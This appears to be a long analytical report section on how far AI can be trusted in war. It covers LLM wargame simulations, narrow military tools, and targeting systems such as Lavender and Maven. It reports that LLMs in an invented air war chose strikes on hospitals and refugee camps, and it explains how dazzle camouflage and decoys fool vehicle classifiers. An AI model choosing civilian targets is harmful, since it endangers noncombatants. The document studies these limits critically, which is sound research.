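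Using the twins reduces the standard error only slightly. If each twin has an 85% chance of giving the same answer as its person, the error falls from 2.1 percentage points for the 500 people alone to about 1.8. The method also needs a current survey of the people being simulated. Analysts could survey American voters, but they can't ask a random sample of Iranian commanders whether they would defect.

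### Ninety simulated crises

Simulations of leaders and states usually lack such a check. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied how LLMs choose targets in an invented air war. Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every country could choose three actions from 30 options, including messages, cyber operations and attacks. Another LLM summarised what had happened, and the countries responded. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

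Llama attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, although only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. Expected deaths per strike also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall estimated the deaths for each civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, from past attacks in UCDP's data.

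The menu probably encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of its 30 actions were strikes and five of those were on civilian targets. But the models mostly avoided civilian targets. Six countries each chose three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252, so random choices would have included about 42 strikes on civilian targets per simulation. Even Llama chose fewer than four. A commander who wanted lawful advice could not accept that rate, but it doesn't suggest that the models favored civilian targets.

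The number of civilian strikes varied greatly between models but did not change significantly when the crisis was moved to another region. That is a bad sign for using these models to study a particular crisis, though the test was limited because only the regional setting changed and the countries had no names or real histories. All three models are also well behind the best current ones.

Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024) argue in *In War and Society, Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them* that when LLMs escalate, this reflects their training data and instructions rather than an inherent tendency, and that a model told to de-escalate will look for ways to do so. This is reassuring if an army wants a cautious adviser, but it is a problem for simulating an adversary, because the designer has to decide how aggressive the simulated leader should be, which may be what the game was meant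 to reveal.

Drinkall's study had no human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues describe a separate game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think-tank, in which national security experts managed a crisis between two nuclear powers. The experts' knowledge of the other side's AI did not significantly affect how they judged the risk of escalation. At one point they sent more surveillance forces towards the adversary while being strongly conciliatory in diplomacy, because they feared that the other side's AI might misread them. An LLM standing in for such players would have to reproduce this kind of reasoning about how others will interpret a move.

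### When there is no real outcome

Because the air war was invented, nobody can say how often it should have escalated. Llama struck a civilian target in 20 of its 30 simulations, but that doesn't imply a two-thirds chance that real leaders would do so. Running more simulations would give a more precise estimate of how Llama behaves in the game, but it wouldn't make Llama any more like a real government.

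Researchers could instead simulate a past war and compare the result with history. Drinkall mentions WarAgent, a 2024 project by Hua and colleagues that simulated both world wars. However, LLMs' training data includes a great deal about 1914, and removing the countries' names might not keep a model from drawing on it if the pattern of alliances is enough to identify them.

Expert judgement is another common but weak check, because language models are good at writing plausible text. A simulated general could give a convincing speech and still make the wrong decision. Hullman and colleagues are sceptical of studies that treat people's failure to tell simulated responses from real ones as evidence of validity.

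Comparing LLMs with human players would be more informative, but the players aren't real leaders and nobody dies if they make a mistake. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to escalate, even to the use of nuclear weapons, because they hide the deaths and suffering. If that is right, LLMs and people could agree in such a game and both be poor predictors of what leaders would do in a real crisis.

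Simulations of leaders can be checked against decisions that are frequent and public, such as votes at the United Nations. GPT-4o's simulated votes were much less accurate for votes held after its training cutoff. Even accurate simulations of votes would be only indirect evidence that a model can simulate decisions to go to war, which are rarer and often made in secret.

A game is a direct test when the question is about the model itself. An army that plans to use an LLM for advice needs to know whether that LLM recommends bombing hospitals, and Drinkall's study was meant to find this out. A simulation can also generate useful ideas that people then check in other ways. If a simulated Iranian commander attacks a pipeline that planners had assumed was safe, the planners can find out whether a real commander could reach it, and their answer won't depend on how realistic the simulation was.

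## Why narrow military tools face an easier problem, and how they still fail

Armies want AI to help answer both whether a commander's missiles can reach a pipeline, which depends on distance, fuel and terrain, and whether he will fire them, which depends on what he believes and what he expects others to do. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue that tools for the first kind of question deserve more trust. They say a tool is easier to trust when its scope is bounded, its training data match the conditions of use, and known physical laws govern the outcome. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) developed the argument in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

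### Scope, data and physical laws

A narrow scope limits how much testers have to cover. Suppose a tool must work in five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, with three kinds of sensor. That makes 60 combinations for one task and 600 for ten. Probasco and colleagues worry about demonstrations of LLM products that act as an all-purpose "battle buddy". One user could ask such a product to identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. They expect that, without clear limits, operators will use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

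Weather forecasting is a best case for data. Instruments constantly measure the temperature and pressure of the same atmosphere that forecasters want to predict, and scientists understand the physics well. Even so, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Data about people and armies are much weaker, because nobody can observe opinions and intentions directly, and armies deliberately hide their most valuable weapons.

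Developers can also use known physical laws to make their own data. They can simulate a missile's flight thousands of times, then fire a real missile to check the simulation, but they can't check a simulated uprising this way. Probasco and colleagues conclude that simulated data may not help with almost all social and political questions, because nobody understands cause and effect in those areas well enough.

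This is a framework for judging tools, and Probasco and colleagues did not test it experimentally. If it is right, performance should get worse, or at least become harder to establish, as tasks depend less on physics.

### From artillery shells to uprisings

The table lists military tasks in roughly that order, and its times are approximate. A labelled case is an example for which someone has recorded the right answer.

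| Task | What the tool predicts | Labelled cases | When errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistics | Where a shell or missile will land | Few needed; test firings supply more | Seconds to minutes |
| Lines of sight | What an observer can see from a given point | Any spot that someone can visit | When someone looks |
| Predictive maintenance | When a part will fail | One for each part that fails or that a mechanic inspects | Days to months |
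| Resupply | What a unit will need and when it can arrive | One for each delivery | Hours to days |
| Vehicle recognition | Whether an image shows a vehicle, and which type | Millions of images | Minutes to days, but some misses never show |
| Courses of action | Which plans are workable | Expert ratings from exercises | Minutes for obvious errors; otherwise in battle |
| Uprisings | Whether a population will revolt | Hundreds at most | Weeks to years |

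For a shell that lands at the height from which it was fired, and ignoring air resistance, the range is

R = v² sin(2θ) ÷ g

where v is the speed at which it leaves the gun, θ is the angle of the barrel and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 metres per second and 45 degrees, the shell lands about 9,180 metres away. If the true speed is 1% higher, it lands about 185 metres further on. Real fire-control software also allows for air resistance and wind, but a small error in an input still causes a small error in the answer, and engineers can calculate its size beforehand. The shell doesn't change course because somebody predicted where it would land.

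Software can calculate a line of sight with geometry alone. Suppose an observer's eyes are 100 metres above sea level and a target 1,000 metres away is at 40 metres. At 400 metres from the observer, the line between them has a height of 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 76 metres, so it clears a 70-metre ridge at that point. If the map leaves out ten-metre trees on the ridge, the software will wrongly report a clear view. The mistake is in the map, and a sniper will notice it on the first look.

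The 2024 paper lists both predictive maintenance and forecasts of political instability as prediction tasks, although the two have little in common. Wear follows physical processes, and an air force may own hundreds of copies of the same part. If mechanics replace a part after every alarm, they never learn whether it would have failed, just as mediators can't know whether a riot would have happened without them. But mechanics can open the removed part and measure the wear.

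Matching trucks to deliveries is the easier part of resupply, once a planner knows the stocks, trucks and roads. FedEx, UPS and Amazon do it every day. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) proposes using similar software to supply artillery units with ammunition and to plan daily air missions. It estimates that scheduling aircraft, which now takes 12 to 18 hours of a 72-hour planning cycle, might take only a few hours. Neither proposal has trial results yet.

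They consider data the main obstacle, because much of the information about an army's own forces is in slides and spreadsheets held by small units. The software might find two available aircraft and two available pilots but lack data on whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile in question. The US Army's supply reports also have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Suppose an artillery unit reports 400 shells but has 250, and fires 150 a day. Even a perfect algorithm could plan a delivery for two days' time, which looks early enough from the report, but the unit will run out after about 40 hours.

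The harder part of resupply is predicting how much ammunition a unit will fire, which depends partly on what the enemy does. Unlike delivery companies, military planners also have to allow for attacks on their trucks.

At the far end of the range, Probasco and colleagues suggest that a tool could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same signs, rather than announce a 90% chance of an uprising. This wording makes clear that the number describes the past. Adding the number of cases would make it more useful, because 90% could mean nine cases out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

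### AI-written battle plans

Proposing a course of action, the military term for an outline plan, falls between these extremes. The US Air Force tested AI tools for this in 2025 in trials called DASH. In the second trial, planners had to plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, about 400 times the human rate. But Major General Robert Claude said some of the AI plans would not have fully worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

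The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as on par with humans in accuracy. Both descriptions can be true if the human plans also contained many errors. The account also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

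If 70% were valid, about 90 of a company's 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid. A commander who needs only one good plan might check three. If errors were independent, the chance that all three were bad would be 0.3³, or under 3%. But a single change would have fixed about two thirds of the invalid recommendations, so many of them probably had the same cause. Three plans from the same tool could easily share one mistake, and if it were subtle, only an expert would find it.

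The third trial gave the best result so far. Tools from six companies and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. The human plans took around 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute.

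The gap probably overstates the tools' advantage. It compares the best of six tools, at 97%, with the human plans in general, at 48%. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their usual training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, including figures on missiles and jammers that the humans often forgot but the best tools retained. The winning company had also prepared the material by hand, adjusting every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance into a form its software could use.

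Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Proposing plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an order. If software performed each step correctly 97% of the time, and errors were independent, only 67% of orders would contain no errors.

These are the Air Force's own results, for tools it hopes to develop further. They are still plausible, and they fit the framework, because much of the task is remembering ranges, fuel and timings and combining them correctly, which computers do well. But a viable plan is one the force could carry out, and nobody in these trials tested whether the plans would defeat an enemy.

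### Why combat models are hard to validate

Predicting whether a plan would succeed requires a model of combat. One of the oldest is a pair of equations by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the sizes of the two armies, and a and b are the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. With equally effective soldiers, an army of 1,000 therefore destroys an army of 800 and has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 soldiers left. But if soldiers in the smaller army are 56% more effective, the two sides are evenly matched.

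Nobody can reliably measure that effectiveness before the battle, because it depends on things such as morale, leadership and surprise. A modeller who chooses its value afterwards can explain almost any result. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) quotes a 1988 US Congress publication that made a similar criticism of a more elaborate model by the analyst Joshua Epstein. The 1988 publication concluded that no such model could predict the outcome of a real conflict, partly because leadership, morale and tactical competence could not be quantified.

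More data might help, but battles are scarce compared with images of trucks. Gallitelli mentions a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991. That is large by a historian's standards, but it covers many kinds of weapons and terrain, and it ends long before cheap drones changed how armies fight.

A 2022 literature review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, cited by Probasco and colleagues, found that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have been adequately validated. Armies still use these models to structure decisions and challenge planners' assumptions. This can be useful even if a model's predictions are poor, as long as nobody treats its estimate of a plan's chance of success as a measured probability.

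### Forecasts of Russian tank losses

Counting destroyed tanks seems much closer to physics than measuring morale does. In *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*, Teagan (2025) used records from WarSpotting, a website that lists Russian losses in Ukraine confirmed by photographs or video. He trained five types of model on data from February 2022 to mid-2025 and forecast losses for the rest of the year.

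The forecasts disagreed widely. ARIMA, a standard statistical model based on past values, predicted 63 to 65 tank losses a month, although elsewhere the paper gives its forecast as 80 to 100. A neural network predicted about 100. Over six months, losses would total 384 tanks at 64 a month and 600 at 100 a month. Teagan gives no error scores and didn't compare the forecasts with later losses, so the study can't show which was better.

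The models also smoothed out sudden escalations. Losses rise when generals order an offensive, and a record of past losses contains little information about that decision. One of the neural networks learned that recorded losses dip at weekends and rise on Mondays, when people upload more pictures. Teagan suspects its forecasts mainly reflect reporting habits. A planner would also want to know how many tanks Russia has left, which a list of destroyed ones can't show.

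A task with a narrow question, a numerical answer and daily data can still depend on human decisions. In that respect, forecasting tank losses is more like forecasting conflict deaths than calculating where a shell will land.

### Finding vehicles in images

Recognising a tank in a picture avoids most of this difficulty, since the tank is either there or not. Far more data is also available for this task. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes Avengers Labs, a platform built around five million labelled battlefield frames. According to the ministry, the platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to find one item.

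This is an official claim, and the ministry gives no false-alarm rate. Without one, the 70% figure is hard to interpret, because a tool that marked every object as a tank would detect 100% of the tanks.

As with outbreaks of war, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when targets are rare. Suppose that a tool examines 10,000 objects, of which 5%, or 500, are real military vehicles, and that it detects 95% of those. It will raise 475 correct alerts. If it also raises a false alarm for 2% of the other 9,500 objects, that adds 190 wrong ones. The share of alerts that are correct is

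475 ÷ (475 + 190) ≈ 71%

Now suppose the tool moves to a region where farm machinery looks more like military vehicles, and the false-alarm rate rises to 10%. It will raise 950 wrong alerts, and the share that are correct becomes

475 ÷ (475 + 950) ≈ 33%

The tool still detects 95% of the vehicles and correctly rules out 90% of other objects. But only one in three of its alerts is now correct, down from about seven in ten.

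Public figures on American systems are older or measure something else. In earlier tests of Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets in images, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the software, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts when the weather suddenly changes the landscape.

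Maven has reportedly improved a great deal since 2024. But the best-known result in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures staffing, so an operator can't use it to judge what share of the alerts are right.

### A flood model leaves Houston

Probasco and colleagues illustrate distribution shift with a model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. If its training images all came from Houston, it might not work in Orenburg, Russia, or Liers, Germany, where the landscape looks very different. They did not measure how much accuracy would fall.

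A flooded house is the same physical thing in all three places, so the question hasn't changed. But a model learns from pixels, and it may have learned signs that work only locally. If most flooded buildings in the Houston images stood on wide, straight streets with brown water around them, the model could partly rely on the streets and the colour. Those signs would be missing in an old German village with narrow lanes, even if nobody was hiding anything.

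An ordinary test can easily miss the problem. If developers set aside a random fifth of the Houston images for testing, the test images will show the same streets and the same flood as the training images, so the model may score very well. A better test leaves out a whole city. With images from five floods, developers could train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they had tested on all five. This would give them only five cases for judging how well the model works in a new city, even if each flood supplied thousands of images.

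The same reasoning applies to Ukraine's five million frames, which all come from one war. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, reports that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 giving it access to the platform to train AI models. The data should suit a tool for finding Russian vehicles in eastern Europe but might be much less useful in a desert. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give nearly the same example of a classifier trained on winter or European scenes that has to find tanks in sand.

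They add that a classifier trained on sharp images may fail when only blurred ones are available. The failure may also go unnoticed, because such tools can assign high confidence to wrong classifications. A rule that sends only low-confidence images to a human would then miss some of the worst errors.

### Striped trucks, decoys and jamming

Unlike floods, enemies try to fool the model. In June 2026, Russian trucks in Ukraine began to appear in black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse AI-assisted drones. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys explaining that the trucks no longer look like the images used to train the classifier. A person can still recognise them easily. Developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but the Russians can then change the pattern. RFE/RL reports that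 a truck with a swirling design has already appeared, and that Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, says both sides keep adapting.

How well the tool works then depends on which side adapts faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier detects 90% of trucks in a familiar pattern and 40% in a new one, and that collecting images and retraining takes two weeks. If the enemy repaints its trucks every six weeks, average detection is

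(2 × 40% + 4 × 90%) ÷ 6 ≈ 73%

If it repaints them every three weeks, average detection falls to about 57%. If it repaints them every two weeks, the classifier is always one pattern behind and detection stays at 40%. A test on last month's images would show 90% detection in all three cases.

It isn't clear how much the stripes help. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) notes that their effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether drones also carry thermal cameras. Paint may do little to hide a hot engine from a thermal camera. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the matter, reports that one commander still considers striped vehicles easy targets.

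Stripes are one of several such tricks. Russia has also covered parked aircraft with tyres to confuse missiles that compare a target with a stored image, according to The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Decoys lower the share of alerts that are correct. In the example with a 2% false-alarm rate, suppose the enemy puts out 500 dummy vehicles and the tool mistakes 95% of them for real ones. Then 475 of its 1,140 alerts are correct, or 42% instead of 71%, even though the tool treats every other object as before.

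An enemy that knows the conditions in which a tool fails can also seek them out. If a classifier works in 95% of conditions but fails in fog, the enemy can wait for fog before moving its trucks. Average accuracy in peacetime tests may therefore overstate accuracy in war.

AI can also make a weapon more robust to jamming. An ordinary radio-controlled drone is useless once a jammer cuts off its pilot, but a drone that can lock on to its target can fly the last stretch by itself. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. A fourfold gain is possible only if at most 25% of strikes succeeded without it. Forces News cites unspecified data for a similar claim, that AI guidance over the last 500 metres can make a novice pilot four times as effective.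 Both figures probably vary a great deal with the pilots, the targets and the strength of the jamming.

The guidance can also fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One video can't show how often this happens, and the technology has improved since.

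Ukraine's developers learn about failures faster than people who forecast wars, because thousands of new pictures can arrive in weeks, whereas new wars are rare. CSIS still judges that the developers' recognition models need continuous real-world updates to stay accurate. Distribution shift therefore affects narrow tools too, but their users have a realistic chance of keeping up with it.

### Testing, recertifying and switching off

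Probasco and colleagues recommend several safeguards, most of which concern the people who use a tool. Developers should first test the tool under different operational conditions and tell users where it works well and badly. A vehicle detector, for example, needs separate scores for snow, forest, desert and blurred images, and for decoys and new camouflage, because a single average could hide a complete failure in snow.

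Commanders should then limit when and where their units may use the tool. Probasco and colleagues give the example of the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. It can fire without a human command, but crews may switch on that setting only under strict conditions and by a fixed procedure. A similar rule could forbid the use of a vehicle detector after heavy snow until somebody has tested it in those conditions.

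A certificate can go out of date as quickly as the camouflage changes, so they also call for frequent or even continuous recertification. This is much more practical for images than for politics, where it can take years for enough new cases to occur. Suppose a detector normally finds 90% of vehicles, and a unit tests it every week on 20 vehicles in known positions. If the unit suspends the detector whenever it finds 15 or fewer, it will wrongly suspend a detector that still finds 90% in about 4% of weekly tests. If the detection rate has fallen to 70%, the unit has about a 76% chance of suspending the detector in the first week.

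The unit has to find those 20 vehicles without relying on the detector. If analysts check only the alerts, they will find false alarms but miss the striped truck that raised no alert. They could label a random sample of footage, but if 5% of objects are vehicles, they would need to check about 400 objects to find 20.

Some failures will be too rare for any one unit to notice, so Probasco and colleagues want armies to record incidents centrally and publish some of the reports. A failure that one unit sees once in two years would appear about 50 times a year in the records of 100 units.

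These are recommendations, and the rules on decision-support systems are less extensive than those on weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a human.

The last safeguard is the authority to stop using the tool. Probasco and colleagues argue that every deployment should be reversible, and that commanders should adjust or end it when conditions change in ways that would affect performance. But this authority is useful only if the unit can do the work another way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that pressure to cut people and time from decisions could leave armies less able to cope when the software fails. If 20 people use the software to do the work of 2,000 and it stops working in a snowstorm, a commander who switches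 it off has too few people to do the work without it.

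## When military tools take on political questions

A tool can also become unreliable because people gradually ask more of it. The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment in finding objects in drone footage. By the Iran war of 2026, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it was combining satellite images with intelligence on enemy troops, suggesting how to strike a target and answering questions in ordinary language. People can now ask such a system political questions, even though none of these additions looks like a move into politics. The answers depend on loyalties, intentions and reactions, which sensors don't record.

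### From vehicles to combatants

A camera can show that something is a truck, but someone has to infer from a man's behaviour whether he belongs to an armed group. The best-documented system for making this inference is Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. According to Woodcock and Rehak's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the software gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group or be close to one. The army sets a threshold, and people above it become targets. The scores come from data such as phone locations, payments and family ties. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, needs examples of known members but not of confirmed non-members.

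Data showing that a person resembles known militants do not establish that he is one, because a militant's brother, landlord or doctor may phone the same people and visit the same houses as he does. The examples of militants were also loosely chosen, since Fortune (2024) reports that they included civil defence workers.

War can also change what the signs mean. Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications that treat frequent changes of phone or address as grounds for suspicion, although Lavender's exact inputs are not public. Suppose that 1% of people are militants, and that before a war 50% of militants and 2% of everyone else change phones often. Someone who changes phones often then has a 20% chance of being a militant. If bombing displaces most of the population, those shares might rise to 60% and 40%,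 and the chance would fall to 1.5%, which would be concept drift caused by the army using the model.

### Lavender and Gospel: the reports and the denials

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender based on what six intelligence officers told them. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. A related system, Gospel, suggests buildings to bomb. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that officers used both systems with extensive oversight before October 2023, but afterwards stopped reviewing each result. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person. According to Longreads (2024), this check was only meant to confirm that the target was male.

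Ynetnews reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its results and concluded that it was right 90% of the time.

The Israeli army, the IDF, denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. In June 2024 it said much the same about Gospel, adding that an authorised officer must approve each target.

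Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts are partly compatible. Software can suggest names under rules that require a careful review, and officers under pressure can still skip the review. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF prioritized speed over accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

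### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of 37,000 identifications were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. They would have been fewer than 0.2% of the non-militants among Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so a system with a low error rate for civilians can still put thousands of them on a list of targets.

The 10% is also an internal estimate, and its meaning depends on how officers checked the sample. If they used the same phone records and informants that had produced the scores, they measured whether two readings of the same evidence agreed. The estimate holds only for the threshold in use at the time. If the army lowered the threshold and added 20,000 people, 40% of whom were not militants, the list would contain 11,700 errors among 57,000 people, or about 21%.

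Checking that a target is male would catch only the women the software had marked by mistake. A male civilian using a militant's old phone would pass. A lack of time alone doesn't explain such a superficial check, because 40 analysts could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 people in four weeks, or about 6,200 hours of work. A proper investigation of each person would take far longer.

Mistakes may go undetected after a strike. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from a Turkish state broadcaster hostile to Israel, repeats a +972 report that the army recorded everyone it killed from the list as a terrorist. If that is true, nobody could use the results of the strikes to correct the model.

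### From troop movements to intentions

A military tool can use satellite images to count the tanks near a border, but the count doesn't reveal whether the government that sent them is planning an attack, holding an exercise, bluffing or undecided. Suppose a rival has massed troops 20 times and attacked twice. Even with a perfect tank count, the tool could only roughly estimate the chance of an attack at 10%, because the estimate rests on two attacks. A government planning a surprise attack will also try to make its preparations look like the 18 cases that did not lead to an attack.

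In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations at Georgia Tech, gives a more general reason for doubt. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that agreed on who would win could usually find a deal that left both better off than fighting. When war breaks out, at least one of them has probably misjudged the other's strength or resolve, and both had reasons to bluff. A model that predicts war from their behaviour has to detect deception that may have fooled the governments themselves.

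Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, imagine a military system that takes on political questions. Some of its models detect departures from normal peacetime activity, such as missile launches or heavier traffic on strategic routes. Others suggest how to use force, partly by predicting the adversary's movements from peacetime data collected and labelled for civilian purposes. Detecting unusual activity is feasible because it doesn't require examples of war. Predicting the adversary's movements relies on peacetime patterns, which are least likely to hold during a conflict.

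One of their historical models for this system is the Petrov incident of 1983, when Soviet early-warning software reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. That expectation was a judgement about what an American government would do, which the satellites did not measure.

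### From lists of targets to political reactions

Before the attack on Iran, Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude produced hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Such rankings can involve political questions, because the importance of killing a supreme leader depends on what his successors, the security forces and the public do next, whereas a radar station's importance depends mostly on its range and position.

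O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July the American commander was reportedly saying that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the targeting systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders have confused striking more targets faster with winning. The data support estimates of what a bomb will destroy, but not of how a government will respond to the loss.

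There is no good evidence that AI produced the political forecast that failed. Vestnik Kavkaza's *США просчитались в оценке ситуации в Иране* reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his enemies' expectation of social collapse was based on AI data as well as spies, but he is not a neutral source. The documented forecast came from David Barnea, head of the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *이스라엘 정보기관, 이란 반정부 세력이 정권 무너뜨릴 것이라 오판*, relaying the New York Times, reports that he told the prime minister Mossad could rally Iran's opposition within days of the war starting. No mass uprising had happened by the fourth week. One analyst said that people who hated the regime stayed at home because they expected to be shot.

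Barnea's defenders have a partial answer. Eyal (2026), in *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran*, reports that the plan also involved a Kurdish invasion and that the United States halted the central operation. If the invasion never took place, a forecast of what would follow it can't be tested.

### The school in Minab

The worst documented failure involving AI in the war concerned a much simpler question, whether a site was still military. On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst noted some of the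 changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database.

An internal Pentagon investigation found that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that none of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. These accounts come from anonymous officials because the Pentagon has not published the investigation, and they don't establish that software chose the school.

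Anyone with a recent picture could have seen that the building was a school, so Minab shows little about AI and political judgement. It does show the limits of human review, because any number of reviewers consulting the same database would have found the same wrong label.

### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes people more important in war. Good data and clear judgement become more valuable as machine learning makes prediction easier, because both are needed to use predictions. By judgement they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

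The same division applies to Lavender. Let p be the probability that a person is a combatant, B the value an army places on killing a combatant, and C the harm it assigns to killing someone who is not. Leaving aside bystanders, an attack makes sense on the army's own terms only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

The threshold is 90% if C is nine times B and 50% if they are equal. Software can estimate p, but B and C are moral and political choices. If the scores are true probabilities, an officer who lowers the threshold from 90% to 50% has decided that a wrongly killed civilian counts for a ninth as much as before, even if the change looks like a technical setting. Someone must also decide how many bystander deaths to accept. Two of +972's sources alleged that early rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, while the IDF says it assesses each strike individually.

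The events in Gaza and Iran support Goldfarb and Lindsay's view of the value of judgement, but they don't suggest that armies will therefore use more of it. Israeli officers reportedly shortened their reviews to seconds, and the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff before Minab.

Lindsay also claims that AI works where institutions make the environment orderly. A ride-hailing company has standard maps, records of millions of trips and courts to enforce its contracts. War has much less of this. He goes through Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's list of eight conditions that favour machine learning, which include clear feedback, large sets of examples and a relation to be learned that doesn't change quickly. Recognising trucks meets most of these conditions until the enemy repaints the trucks, while predicting an uprising meets almost none. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful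 in logistics and administration.

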